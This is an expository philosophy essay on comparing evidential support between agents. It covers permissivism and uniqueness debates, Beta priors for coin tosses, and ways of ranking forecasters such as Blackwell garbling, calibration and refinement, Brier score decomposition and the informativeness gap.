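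Philosophers who regard reasons as basic deny that we can explain them by probability or anything else. Nair shows that these philosophers can still use the mathematics of probability if they take the strengths of reasons for belief as given, require them to obey nine axioms, and define probabilities from them. One axiom is that if a claim entails a further fact, that fact is normally a reason to believe the claim. Another links pairs of reasons. For example, if the claim is that a playing card is the seven of spades, "the card is black" supports it with a ratio of 51/25, or 2.04, and "the card is red or is the seven of spades" with a ratio of 51/26, or 1.96. In any such pair, if one ratio is x, the other is x/(x − 1), so one is large only if the other is close to 1.

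A theorist who starts from reasons has to assume this relation, which can be derived from probabilities in two lines. The theorist also has to assume that reasons have numerical strengths, and Nair admits that this part of his first challenge remains unresolved for this approach.

Some accounts that treat reasons as basic avoid numbers, but then they give us no way to compare two people's reasons. T. M. Scanlon, for example, explains one reason outweighing another in terms of a single agent, for whom the weaker reason would be sufficient if the stronger one were absent. This may explain how a doctor's scan outweighs her patient's healthy appearance. But we can't use it to compare the strength of her scan with that of the biopsy in a colleague's file, because no single agent is weighing the two.

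Other philosophers say that the strength of a reason is the amount of support it provides, and that support is the more basic notion. We can then compare different people's reasons by how much support each provides. This is the most natural account for comparing agents, but it leaves open how the support from several reasons combines. For beliefs, we can combine it using the log-likelihood rule.

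### Doubts about separate reasons

All these accounts treat single facts as reasons. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) doubt that a single fact usually supports anything on its own. In one of their examples, a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella. She eats it anyway because a renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless, and this seems reasonable. Her counterpart Louise knows that salmonella is harmful but doesn't know that the fish contains it. Each woman has only one of the two facts she would need to support the belief that the fish will make her ill.

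Fogal and Worsnip conclude that support usually comes from a cluster of facts, none of which has a special claim to be "the reason". Which fact we call the reason depends on what our listener already knows. For example, if she already knows that a fish contains salmonella, the reason we give for not eating it is that salmonella makes people ill. Fogal and Worsnip suggest that we may need to look at someone's total evidence to judge whether she should respond to such support.

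If Lois and the waiter both have the evidence "the fish contains salmonella", but only he knows that salmonella is dangerous, the belief that the fish will make her ill is much better supported for him. Comparing only the item they share would give a tie. A Bayesian can say that this item has a high likelihood ratio given his other information and a ratio near 1 given hers. This description still refers to separate items, but the strength of each depends on the rest of the agent's evidence.

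According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Hawthorne, Ofra Magidor and Michael Titelbaum reject talk of weighing reasons partly because the strengths of reasons are too unlike the weights of physical objects. Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010) raises a more general worry, based on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

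Titelbaum argues that such puzzles affect every account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, not only the formal ones. He holds that evidential propositions do not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others in any substantial way. If he is right, comparing whole bodies of evidence is no safer than comparing single items. Each green emerald is equally probable whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1, and it is still 1 after a million such emeralds. Preferring "green" must depend on something besides the observations, such as a prior or a choice of vocabulary.

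### What comparing item by item is good for

Going through the evidence one item at a time is a good way to locate a disagreement. Suppose a surgeon and a radiologist have the same patient file and start from the same odds of a malignant tumour. They take the items in the same order, and each writes down the likelihood ratio of every item given the ones before it.

| | Odds before | Scan | Examination | Blood test | Odds after | Probability |
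|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 : 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 : 1 | 0.86 |
| Radiologist | 1 : 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 : 2 | 0.60 |

Their final odds differ by a factor of 4, and the whole difference comes from the examination. The radiologist thinks the surgeon felt only the swelling that the scan had already shown. The doctors could not have found the source of their disagreement by comparing only their final probabilities. Now they know that they needn't argue about the blood test, and that either the surgeon is counting the swelling twice or the radiologist is ignoring new evidence.

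The order in which the doctors consider the evidence still affects where their disagreement appears. If they begin with the examination, the surgeon gives it a ratio of 4 and the scan a ratio of 3, as before. The radiologist, who thinks both revealed the same swelling, gives the examination 3 and the scan 1. The doctors now differ over both items, though their final odds still differ by a factor of 4. Their underlying disagreement is about how the scan and the examination are related.

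A list of items also makes it easier to correct mistakes. If the laboratory admits that it mixed up the blood samples, and the test was independent of the other findings, each doctor can divide their final odds by 2. The surgeon's probability falls to 0.75 and the radiologist's to 0.43. Without the list, the doctors would have to reassess the whole file.

### Can only the whole settle who is better supported?

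Whose belief is better supported depends on each agent's total evidence, as the examples of the travel guides, the party and the fish suggest. But we can sometimes find out whose belief is better supported without comparing all the evidence, because some comparisons of single items are conclusive.

If a single item of evidence entails a claim, further evidence cannot lower the claim's probability. For example, if someone is certain that she has seen the seven of spades, nobody's belief about the card's colour can be better supported than hers, whatever else she knows. But if she might have misread the card, evidence about her eyesight or the lighting also matters.

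We can also compare the support two agents have by matching their items, without calculating either total, when the agents start from the same odds and all their items are independent in the way the addition rule requires. If every item favours the claim, and we can pair each of Ben's items with a different item of Ana's that is at least as strong, the claim is at least as well supported for her as for him. But we have to know that the items are independent, and Tom's travel guides show how much independence can matter.

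The most useful case is when the agents share most of their evidence. Suppose two doctors have the same file on a patient, and each then receives one new result. Given what is in the file, one doctor's scan has a ratio of 6 and the other's blood test has a ratio of 4. Whatever odds of a tumour the file supports, the doctor with the scan multiplies them by 6 and her colleague multiplies them by 4. Unless the file has already settled the question, she therefore has better support for believing there is a tumour, and neither doctor has to work out the odds from the file. But the ratios must take account of what the file contains. If it already includes yesterday's scan from the same machine, with the same shadow in the same place, today's scan may have a ratio close to 1, and the doctor with the blood test then has the better support.

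## Whether the same evidence supports the same belief for everyone

The two doctors who shared a patient's file were easy to compare because they started from the same odds and interpreted the file the same way. Agents often differ in both respects. Suppose Kate has seen ten tosses of a bent coin, eight of them heads, and Hugh has seen a hundred other tosses of the same coin, eighty of them heads. Both believe that the next toss will land heads. Whose belief is better supported depends on what it was reasonable to think about the coin before seeing any tosses.

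A convenient way to describe an opinion about a coin is a *Beta prior*, written Beta(a, b), which spreads credence over all the possible chances of heads. It affects predictions exactly as a + b imagined earlier tosses would, if a of them had landed heads. After h heads in n real tosses, the credence that the next toss will land heads is

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads as equally likely and works like one imagined head and one imagined tail. Beta(10, 10) suits someone fairly confident the coin is close to fair, and Beta(90, 10) suits someone nearly sure it strongly favours heads.

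| Prior | Before any real tosses | Kate (8 heads in 10) | Hugh (80 heads in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 81/102 = 0.79 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 90/120 = 0.75 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 98/110 = 0.89 | 170/200 = 0.85 |

Hugh's belief is better supported on the first two priors and Kate's on the last. Both samples contain 80 per cent heads, so both move the credence towards 0.8, but Hugh's moves it further because it is larger. Hugh therefore ends up with the higher credence if the starting credence is below 0.8, and Kate does if it is above 0.8.

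So far Kate and Hugh have used the same prior. If Kate instead has the uniform prior and Hugh has Beta(10, 10), each arrives at exactly 0.75, even though Hugh's evidence gives the higher figure on either prior. Their figures match only because they used different priors. To compare how well their evidence supports the belief, we need to apply the same prior to both.

More evidence makes the choice of prior less important. If each agent had seen a hundred times as many tosses with the same share of heads, all six credences in the table would lie between 0.79 and 0.81. Their order would still depend on the prior, but the differences would matter to hardly anyone. But for many questions, such as who committed a crime, there are never thousands of repeated trials.

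### Uniqueness and permissivism

*Uniqueness* is the view that, for any body of total evidence and any claim, at most one attitude to the claim is rational for anyone who has that evidence. *Permissivism* is the view that uniqueness is false, which requires only one case in which the same evidence makes two attitudes to a claim rational. If uniqueness is true, at most one row of the table is correct for people with Kate's and Hugh's background information.

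*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) distinguishes three strengths of permissivism. On the extreme version, some evidence permits either believing a claim or believing its denial. On the moderate version, it may permit either believing the claim or suspending judgment. Credal permissivism requires only that some evidence permits more than one credence, which is enough to create a problem for Kate and Hugh.

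Titelbaum and Kopec's *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* also distinguishes two versions of Uniqueness that matter differently for comparing agents, one about evidence and claims and the other about people. Someone could hold that some evidence supports a claim to degree 0.7 exactly, but still count a person who believes it to degree 0.68 as rational, because nobody can judge evidence so finely. This view is permissive about people but keeps the scale of support. Titelbaum and Kopec reject the scale. They deny that the evidence and the claim alone fix a degree of support, except when the evidence entails or refutes the claim.

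Even uniqueness doesn't guarantee that we can rank two agents' beliefs by evidential support. *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (Dogramaci and Horowitz, 2016) points out that the one rational attitude might be an imprecise credence. If Kate's evidence required the range from 0.6 to 0.8 and Hugh's required the range from 0.65 to 0.75, neither belief would clearly have more support.

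The usual motivation for permissivism is that careful experts disagree. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, cites Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who study the same findings and reach different conclusions about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has observed that people rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. A defender of uniqueness could use this to explain the disagreement. Schoenfield replies that if shopping in Ohio could give someone relevant evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has visited more of Ohio's grocery stores.

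Schoenfield also doubts that anything could make a single credence correct. Everyone should be confident that more than three hundred elephants exist, but it is hard to see what would make one exact degree of confidence the right one. Carnap tried and failed to find principles that would determine such numbers. Similarly, uniqueness about belief implies that there is some smallest number of black ravens a person must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. General rules of good reasoning don't seem precise enough to make that number 28 instead of 27.

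### White's arguments

The philosopher Roger White argues that permissivism makes a person's beliefs arbitrary. As Schoenfield presents it, his argument concerns someone choosing how to form a belief:

1. Suppose some evidence makes it equally rational to believe a claim and to believe its denial.
2. One pill would cause the belief and another would cause its denial, so a person who takes either at random ends up with a rational belief.
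3. If the two beliefs are equally rational, weighing the evidence is no more likely to lead to the truth than taking a random pill.
4. But a person who wants the truth should prefer to weigh the evidence.
5. So no evidence makes both beliefs equally rational.

Schoenfield rejects the third step. She thinks that what people should believe depends partly on their *epistemic standards*. A person's standards are a function from bodies of evidence to attitudes, which she expects to lead her to the truth. A pill that changed her belief but not her standards might give her a belief that her standards count against. A pill that changed her standards would replace them with ones she now considers less reliable. Either way, she has a reason to weigh the evidence instead of taking the pill.

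One may ask why a person should trust her own standards if other standards are equally rational. Schoenfield admits that the person can give no reason that doesn't already rely on those standards, but a defender of uniqueness can't independently justify the supposedly correct standards either. That seems right, though it means that on Schoenfield's view a person may regard a rival's belief as fully rational and yet less likely to be true than her own. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness, and proposes a different way of using standards to remove it.

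Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* argues against uniqueness for agents in general. In *Online Papers*, Kelly describes the paper as a contribution to a debate with White. According to Dogramaci and Horowitz, Kelly thinks White's arguments show at most that no single person could be rationally free to take either of two attitudes. Kate could still be permitted only one attitude and Hugh only another. This reply makes comparisons between people harder because it confines permissivism to differences between agents.

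Tokhadze sets out another of White's arguments, which has three premises. The first is that if evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily. The second is that no evidence supports both a claim and its denial. The third is that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when one's total evidence supports it. It follows that if one person rationally believes a claim on some total evidence, nobody with the same total evidence could rationally believe its denial.

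White defends the premise about necessity against an apparent counterexample. A fuel gauge that reads "full" supports the belief that the tank is full, but not if we know the gauge is stuck. White answers that we should count what we know about the gauge as part of the evidence. Once we have specified all the evidence, he finds it hard to see how it could have supported a different conclusion.

### Support as a three-place relation

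Permissivists reply that White has left out something besides background knowledge. Many of them treat support as a relation between evidence, a claim and a standard. Tokhadze quotes Igor Douven's complaint that White relies on "a superseded view of evidential support", on which support relates only evidence and a claim. In Schoenfield's comparison, White pictures one dial, which would have to point in two directions at once if the evidence permitted both beliefs. Schoenfield pictures a separate dial for each reasonable standard, each pointing in only one direction.

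In the coin table, Kate's evidence supports heads to degree 0.75 relative to the uniform prior and to degree 0.60 relative to Beta(10, 10). Both statements are true for everyone, including Hugh. A permissivist can therefore accept White's point that support holds necessarily, provided that we state the standard, but she rejects the assumption that one standard is correct for everyone.

Tokhadze tries to limit this freedom with a weaker principle than White's. Under this principle, two rational people with the same background evidence must agree on whether a new finding is more probable if a claim is true than if it is false, but they may disagree about how probable the claim is. Since a finding raises a claim's probability exactly when the finding is more probable if the claim is true, it cannot raise the probability for one person and lower it for the other. Tokhadze uses the principle to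 argue that two people who both suspend judgment cannot rationally reach opposite beliefs from the same new evidence.

Tokhadze's principle excludes some combinations of priors for the coin. Eight heads in ten tosses raise the credence in heads on the next toss from 0.50 to 0.75 on the uniform prior, but lower it from 0.90 to 0.89 on Beta(90, 10). If both priors are rational for people with the same background evidence, the principle is false. A permissivist who accepts both priors as rational has no reason to accept the principle, since for a claim about the next toss, the probability of the evidence depends on opinions about the coin's bias.

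Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem for permissivists who allow many credences but not all. Suppose a juror's evidence permits any credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. He cannot tell exactly where the range ends, so he should think its lower limit might be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A credence of 0.4 is then certainly rational, while 0.3 might not be. Schultheis thinks it is irrational for the juror to take the riskier option when he knows of a safer one, so 0.3 is not permitted. The same reasoning applies to the edge of any such range.

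This argument doesn't affect uniqueness, because if only one credence is rational and the juror is unsure which, he knows of no safe alternative. It also doesn't affect the extreme view that any credences are rational if they obey the axioms of probability. The argument against moderate permissivism assumes that the juror should aim to be rational. If Schoenfield is right, the juror should instead adopt the credence that his own standards recommend, because he expects them to bring him closest to the truth. Moving to 0.4 for safety would mean holding a credence he considers less accurate.

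### The usefulness of calling people rational

Dogramaci and Horowitz offer an argument for uniqueness that is meant to apply directly to differences between people. It starts from the social practice of criticising some beliefs as irrational and praising others:

1. This practice helps us to get true beliefs about things that interest us.
2. The best explanation is that it encourages people to share reliable rules for forming beliefs, so that they can rely on one another's testimony.
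3. Shared rules can do this fully only if rationality requires one response to each body of evidence.
4. So we should conclude that uniqueness is true.

They call people who share such rules *epistemic surrogates*. If you look into Bob's office and report that he is there, I can adopt your belief, because I would have formed it too if I had looked. Surrogates can divide up the work of collecting evidence and reasoning from it. They can also forget their evidence and report only their conclusions.

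Much of the support for the argument comes from the failure of simpler explanations of why we call beliefs irrational. We cannot be aiming only at consistency, because we criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are consistent. Nor can we be aiming only at reliability, because most philosophers would call a clairvoyant irrational if he had no reason to trust his visions, even if they were nearly always right. Dogramaci and Horowitz explain this by the work that checking takes. Before we could safely rely on the clairvoyant, we would have to investigate his record, and by then we might have answered the question ourselves.

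A permissivist might trust only people who share her standards but still call some others rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that when we don't trust someone's beliefs, we usually don't call her rational either, as when someone says that her sister has been brainwashed about politics. They add that it would be pointless to praise people as rational if we would not adopt their beliefs. They give a similar answer to Kelly's suggestion that rational people may differ in how they balance finding truths against avoiding errors. On their view, calling someone rational means being ready to adopt her beliefs without examining her evidence.

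Defenders of a single rational credence argue that it is no harder to enforce than a range of credences, because the edges of a range are just as hard to identify as a single value. They add that a demanding standard can be useful even if nobody fully meets it. For example, a teacher who rarely gives the top mark may get better essays than one who gives it freely.

The third premise is the weakest. Relying on testimony doesn't always require shared standards, because a listener can sometimes correct for the difference. If Hugh reports a credence of 0.85, and Kate knows that he used Beta(90, 10) and saw a hundred tosses, she can work out that 80 landed heads (0.85 × 200 − 90). On the uniform prior, that evidence gives her a credence of 0.79. Dogramaci and Horowitz can fairly object that she had to learn Hugh's prior first, which takes effort, but that shows only that sharing a standard is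 more efficient.

A shared standard can also be useful without being uniquely correct. Builders benefit from using the same unit of length, but that doesn't make the metre the only rational unit. Dogramaci and Horowitz would say that epistemic standards differ from units of length because following our own standards leads to the most accurate beliefs. But people with other standards can say the same about theirs. *Permissive metaepistemology* develops two permissivist accounts of the value of rational belief in response to such arguments.

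### Dependence on language

A prior is only part of a standard. The puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which Titelbaum generalises, also arises for the coin. Suppose we say that a toss lands "hails" if it lands heads before midnight or tails later. Kate and Hugh saw all their tosses before midnight, so Kate has seen eight hails in ten and Hugh eighty in a hundred. The next toss will be after midnight, so it will land hails only if it lands tails.

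If we apply the uniform prior to the chance of hails, Kate's credence that the next toss will land hails is 0.75 and Hugh's is 0.79. But for this toss "hails" means tails, so their credences in heads are 0.25 and 0.21, and belief in heads now has more support for Kate. We used the same observations and formula as before and changed only the word to which we applied the formula.

Titelbaum proves that two assumptions about evidence are inconsistent. The first is that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when none of the three is logically tied to the others. The second is that favouring depends only on logical form, so that evidence favours neither hypothesis if swapping predicates turns each into the other and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged. For any evidence and hypotheses that fit the first assumption, Titelbaum shows how to construct a language in which such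 a swap is possible.

Any substantial relation of support must therefore treat some properties, such as being green or landing heads, differently from others before any evidence comes in. Titelbaum asks how an agent could find out which properties are special. If this is an empirical matter, she has to learn it from her evidence. But to know what her evidence favours, she must already know which properties are special, so her reasoning is circular.

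One could hold that agents can know without evidence which properties matter, or that evidence objectively favours some hypotheses but agents can never tell when it does. Titelbaum prefers a third option, which is to deny that evidence objectively favours any hypothesis except by entailment and to treat support as relative to features of the agent.

That last option is hard to accept, because the probability axioms alone also allow a prior on which a long run of heads makes tails more likely. Many people will find it easier to believe that we can know, without evidence, that "heads" is a better word for predicting coins than "hails". The argument shows that a common standard of support has to include a vocabulary, but two agents who use the same vocabulary can still compare their support.

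### Separating evidence from reasoning

Most Bayesian models describe an agent by her credences alone, which hides whether two people differ in what they have learned or in how they reason from it. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, uses a model developed with Brössel that keeps the two apart. It represents an agent by a pair, consisting of her *reasoning commitments* R and her total evidence T. R is a probability function that expresses how far she judges that any body of evidence would support any claim. Her credence in a claim p is then

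Cr(p) = R(p | T).

Two agents can differ in their evidence (T), which Eder calls an evidential mismatch, or in their reasoning (R), a reasoning mismatch. Agents with both mismatches can still have the same credence. Kate and Hugh, for example, have different evidence and different priors (hers is uniform and his is Beta(10, 10)), but both arrive at a credence of 0.75.

The separation also lets us take evidence from one person and judgment from another. In an example from Brössel and Eder, a theoretical physicist considers an experimental colleague excellent at gathering data but a fool about what the data show. The theorist would like to adopt the colleague's evidence and ignore her conclusions. (How a person should change her own credence when an equally able colleague disagrees is a further question.)

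We compare two agents' evidence in this model by holding R fixed and changing only T, reading across one row of the coin table. We compare their ways of reasoning by holding T fixed and reading down a column. Eder does not assume that one set of commitments is uniquely rational, so permissivists can use the model too.

Its main difficulty is deciding what belongs in R. Kate's Beta(90, 10) prior, like that of the doctor who started at 0.90, might rest on earlier evidence, which belongs in T, or on mere optimism, which belongs in R. The imagined tosses enter the formula the same way in either case, so we have to ask where her prior came from.

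### What a permissivist can compare

A permissivist can still say that one agent's belief is better supported than another's if it has more support on every reasonable standard. Tokhadze describes a similar proposal by Patrick Maher that a single finding confirms a claim only if it raises the claim's probability on every rationally permissible prior.

For some claims this test gives a clear answer. Suppose Kate and Hugh know that the coin came from a box that holds only fair coins and coins with a 0.8 chance of heads. They want to know whether theirs is one of the biased coins. Kate's tosses have a likelihood ratio of

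(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9,

and Hugh's have the tenth power of this, or about 235 million. Whatever odds they both start from, short of certainty, the belief that the coin is biased is better supported for Hugh. Even if each used a different prior, Hugh would end up more confident unless Kate's initial odds were more than 34 million times his.

The test doesn't rank Hugh's and Kate's beliefs about the next toss of the original coin if Beta(10, 10) and Beta(90, 10) are both reasonable. The beliefs aren't tied, because any further evidence for one side would break a tie. If Hugh saw one more toss land heads, his belief would gain support on both priors, but Kate's would still be better supported on Beta(90, 10). Graf (2024), in *On the Nature and Relationship of Individual and Collective Justification*, treats permissive cases as conflicts between epistemic standards and connects them with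 *incommensurability*, the absence of a common measure.

How often the test gives an answer depends on which standards count as reasonable. If every reasonable Beta prior puts the initial chance of heads below 0.8, Hugh's belief is better supported, however much those priors differ in other ways. As we count more priors as reasonable, fewer rankings hold under all of them. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* criticizes permissivists for seeking single counterexamples to uniqueness without explaining how far epistemic permission extends, and the test needs that explanation.

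The alternative is to state the comparison relative to a named standard, for example "on a uniform prior, heads is better supported for Hugh than for Kate". A permissivist and a defender of uniqueness can both accept this. If someone has to act on the comparison, the natural standard is her own, applied to each agent's evidence. A gambler who thinks the coin is probably close to fair should consider heads better supported by Hugh's evidence than by Kate's, even if Kate reports a higher credence because she started from a Beta(90, 10) prior.

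Defenders of uniqueness have to do much the same in practice, because they believe that one prior is correct but don't know which. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. It still affects what we say when reasonable-looking priors produce different rankings of two agents. A defender of uniqueness who accepts precise credences will say that we don't know whose belief is better supported, while a permissivist can say that there may be nothing more to know.

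## Telling from predictions which agent is better informed

We could list Kate's and Hugh's evidence toss by toss, but an onlooker usually can't see what two agents know, only what they predict. A patient can't inspect a doctor's thirty years of experience, and a farmer who hears two weather forecasts can't see the forecasters' charts. But if both agents have made many predictions about events whose outcomes are now known, the onlooker can sometimes work out which agent is better informed.

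The simplest ranking is by inclusion. Emily saw all of Jacob's draws from the urn and fifteen more, so she is at least as well informed as he is. Good's theorem implies that she can also expect to decide at least as well, whatever the decision. This is true whichever prior we apply to both of them, so permissivists and defenders of uniqueness can agree on it. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives inclusion as one of two cases where the ranking of information sources is intuitive: seeing two quantities is more informative than seeing one of them, and adding noise to a signal makes it less informative. Inclusion seldom holds between two people, because each usually knows something the other doesn't. The idea of adding noise leads to a ranking that applies more widely.

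### Adding noise: the Blackwell order

Suppose it rains on half of all days. Each evening, two forecasters give the chance of rain the next day. Forecaster A says 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while forecaster B says 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Both are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply. For example, it rains on 90 per cent of the days for which A said 0.9.

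We can produce forecasts like B's by taking A's and adding noise. Each evening, keep A's direction with probability 3/4 and reverse it with probability 1/4. Then say 0.7 if the result points to rain and 0.3 if it points to a dry day. On the days with a new forecast of 0.7, it rains with a frequency of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

as it does when B says 0.7.

In general, B's signal is a *garbling* of A's if there are fixed probabilities h(y | x) of turning A's message x into the message y such that

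P(B says y | weather) = Σx h(y | x) × P(A says x | weather),

both for wet days and for dry ones. The probabilities h must not depend on the weather, so the noise can destroy information but cannot add any.

In the *Blackwell order*, one source is at least as informative as another if the second is a garbling of the first, that is, the first with noise added. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the first source is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the user's prior and aims. One direction is easy to prove. Someone with the first source can add the noise herself and then do what she would do with the second, so she can do at least as well. The harder direction is that if the first source is at least as useful for every decision, some garbling turns it into the second.

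Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, describes garbling as mimicry. If A has a large archive of B's past forecasts, A can learn how often B gives each forecast when A gives a particular one, then use those frequencies to draw an imitation forecast at random. If B's signal is a garbling of A's, the imitations have the same statistical properties as B's real forecasts and get the same average score, though any single imitation may differ from B's forecast on that occasion.

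Garbling B's forecasts by adding noise cannot produce A's. Noise mixes different days together, which averages their frequencies of rain, and an average of 0.7 and 0.3 cannot be as high as 0.9.

### Comparing calibrated forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied Blackwell's idea to forecasters with long records. They call one calibrated forecaster *at least as refined* as another if garbling the first's forecasts can produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as the second's. This ranks calibrated forecasters the same way as the Blackwell order. The least refined forecaster gives the overall frequency of rain every day, and the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

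We don't have to search for a garbling to find out whether one exists. For any threshold t, let

S(t) = Σ (t − x) × v(x), summed over forecasts x below t,

where v(x) is the share of days on which the forecaster says x. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when S(t) is at least as high for the first at every threshold. Once we know that both are calibrated, we therefore need only know how often each uses each number. Roughly, the more refined forecaster gives more extreme forecasts. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, puts this from the listener's side. If you already have a good idea what a calibrated expert will say, you gain little by asking.

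A third forecaster, C, says 0 on a fifth of days and 0.625 on the rest. C is calibrated too, and 0.8 × 0.625 gives the right overall frequency of 0.5. Neither A nor C is more informative than the other in the Blackwell order. Adding noise to A's forecasts cannot produce a forecast after which it never rains, because it rains at least 10 per cent of the time after either of A's forecasts. Nor can adding noise to C's forecasts produce one after which it rains 90 per cent of the time, because C's highest frequency is 62.5 per cent.

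Which forecaster is more useful therefore depends on the user. Suppose a stallholder has £100 of stock that rain would ruin, and she can hire a cover for £20 a day. She should hire it when the chance of rain is above 0.2. When the forecast x is lower than that, she goes without and saves £20 − £100x on average. So she saves an average of £100 × S(0.2) a day compared with hiring the cover every day. The table gives her average daily cost, including ruined stock, at five cover prices.

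| Price of cover | Following A | Following B | Following C | Told 0.5 every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £5.00 | £5.00 | £4.00 | £5.00 |
| £20 | £15.00 | £20.00 | £16.00 | £20.00 |
| £50 | £30.00 | £40.00 | £40.00 | £50.00 |
| £65 | £37.50 | £47.50 | £50.00 | £50.00 |
| £95 | £50.00 | £50.00 | £50.00 | £50.00 |

A never costs her more than B does, as Blackwell's theorem requires. She does better with C than with A if the cover costs less than a sixth of the value of her stock, or about £16.67, because cheap cover is worth skipping only when rain is very unlikely, and only C ever rules rain out. Between £16.67 and £90 she does better with A, and above £90 she never hires the cover with either. A and C are therefore unranked. So are B and C, since C is better for her below £50 and B is better between £50 and £70. Yes-or-no choices like hers are enough to test the order, because if one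 calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another at every price, that forecaster is at least as good for every decision that depends on whether it rains.

If the stallholder learns the price of the cover before she picks a forecaster, she can use C when the cover is cheap and A when it is expensive. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) studies the value of being able to choose between sources in this way. Choosing from a set of sources is at least as valuable as having a single rival source for every decision exactly when some fixed lottery over the set, with the user told which source it picked, is at least as informative as the rival in the Blackwell order. For example, being able to choose between A and C is at least as good as having a forecaster who tosses a coin each evening, reads out A's or C's forecast accordingly, and says whose it is, although neither A nor C alone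 is at least as good as that forecaster for every user.

### Calibration and refinement in a score

A scoring rule ranks every pair of forecasters, including those the Blackwell order leaves unranked. A *proper* scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating her actual credence. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better. A scores 0.09, C 0.1875 and B 0.21, and someone who says 0.5 every day scores 0.25.

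DeGroot and Fienberg show that if one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, every strictly proper score ranks the more refined one higher. (A score is strictly proper if stating one's actual credence is the only way to get the best expected result.) If neither is more refined, the ranking can depend on which score is used. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* (2025), it rains on five days out of ten. One calibrated forecaster says 0.2 on five days and 0.8 on the other five. Another says 0.5 on six days, 0 on two and 1 on two. The second does better on the Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better), but the first does slightly better on the spherical score, which is also proper. Foster and Hart also point out that every decision based on forecasts generates its own proper score. The stallholder's costs are one such score, and they rank C above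 A when the cover costs £5.

For forecasters who are not calibrated, we can divide the Brier score into two parts. Put all the days with the same forecast x together, and let r(x) be the actual frequency of rain on those days. Then

Brier score = Σ v(x) × [x − r(x)]² + Σ v(x) × r(x) × [1 − r(x)].

The first sum is the *calibration* part, which is zero if every forecast matches the frequency of rain. The second is the *refinement* part, which is low if each group of days is nearly all wet or nearly all dry. Suppose A had said 0.75 whenever it said 0.9, and 0.25 whenever it said 0.1. The refinement part would still be 0.09, and the calibration part would rise from 0 to 0.15² = 0.0225. The total of 0.1125 would still be much better than the calibrated B's 0.21. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every proper score for yes-or-no events splits into these two parts, and Bröcker extended the result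 to events with several possible outcomes.

Foster and Hart (2022) use this division in *Calibeating* to explain why calibration alone does not show expertise. They describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labelling each bin with a probability. Calibration tests only the labels. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain before every wet day and 0 per cent before every dry one, while another always says 50 per cent. Both are calibrated, but only the first knows anything about which days will be wet.

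A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the overall frequency of rain. In 1998 Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a randomised procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The procedure requires no knowledge of meteorology, so passing a calibration test does not show that a forecaster has any. Forecasters show their knowledge in how they sort days into bins. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, rain usually lasts exactly two days. Someone who has noticed this can put days that follow one day of rain in a different bin from days that follow two. If the pattern holds 90 per cent of the time, the variance within each of these bins is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

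An onlooker can correct a forecaster's calibration by replacing each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, even if the weather follows no stable pattern, the corrected forecasts do at least as well in the long run as the originals would have done with their calibration error removed. But this correction can't separate wet days from dry ones that the forecaster gave the same probability. So to tell who has better information, we should compare refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Calibration shows whether we can take an agent's numbers at face value.

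### The informativeness gap

Many people act on a forecast without correcting it. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure how much better one forecaster can be than another for such people, even if neither forecaster is calibrated. The *informativeness gap* of one forecaster over another is the largest advantage in average payoff, across all decisions, from following the first instead of the second. To fix the scale, they consider only decisions in which each option's payoff differs by at most 1 between a wet and a dry day.

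They prove that one kind of decision is enough to find the gap. The user has to buy or sell, at a price of t, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. She buys if the forecast is above t and sells if it is below. For calibrated forecasters, the gap of the first over the second is

2 × max over t of [S₁(t) − S₂(t)].

A's gap over B is 0.20. B's gap over A is zero because A is at least as good as B for every decision. A's gap over C is 0.275, reached at a ticket price of 62.5p, and C's gap over A is 0.04, reached at 10p. So although the Blackwell order doesn't rank A and C, a user can lose up to 27.5p a ticket by choosing C over A, but at most 4p by choosing A over C.

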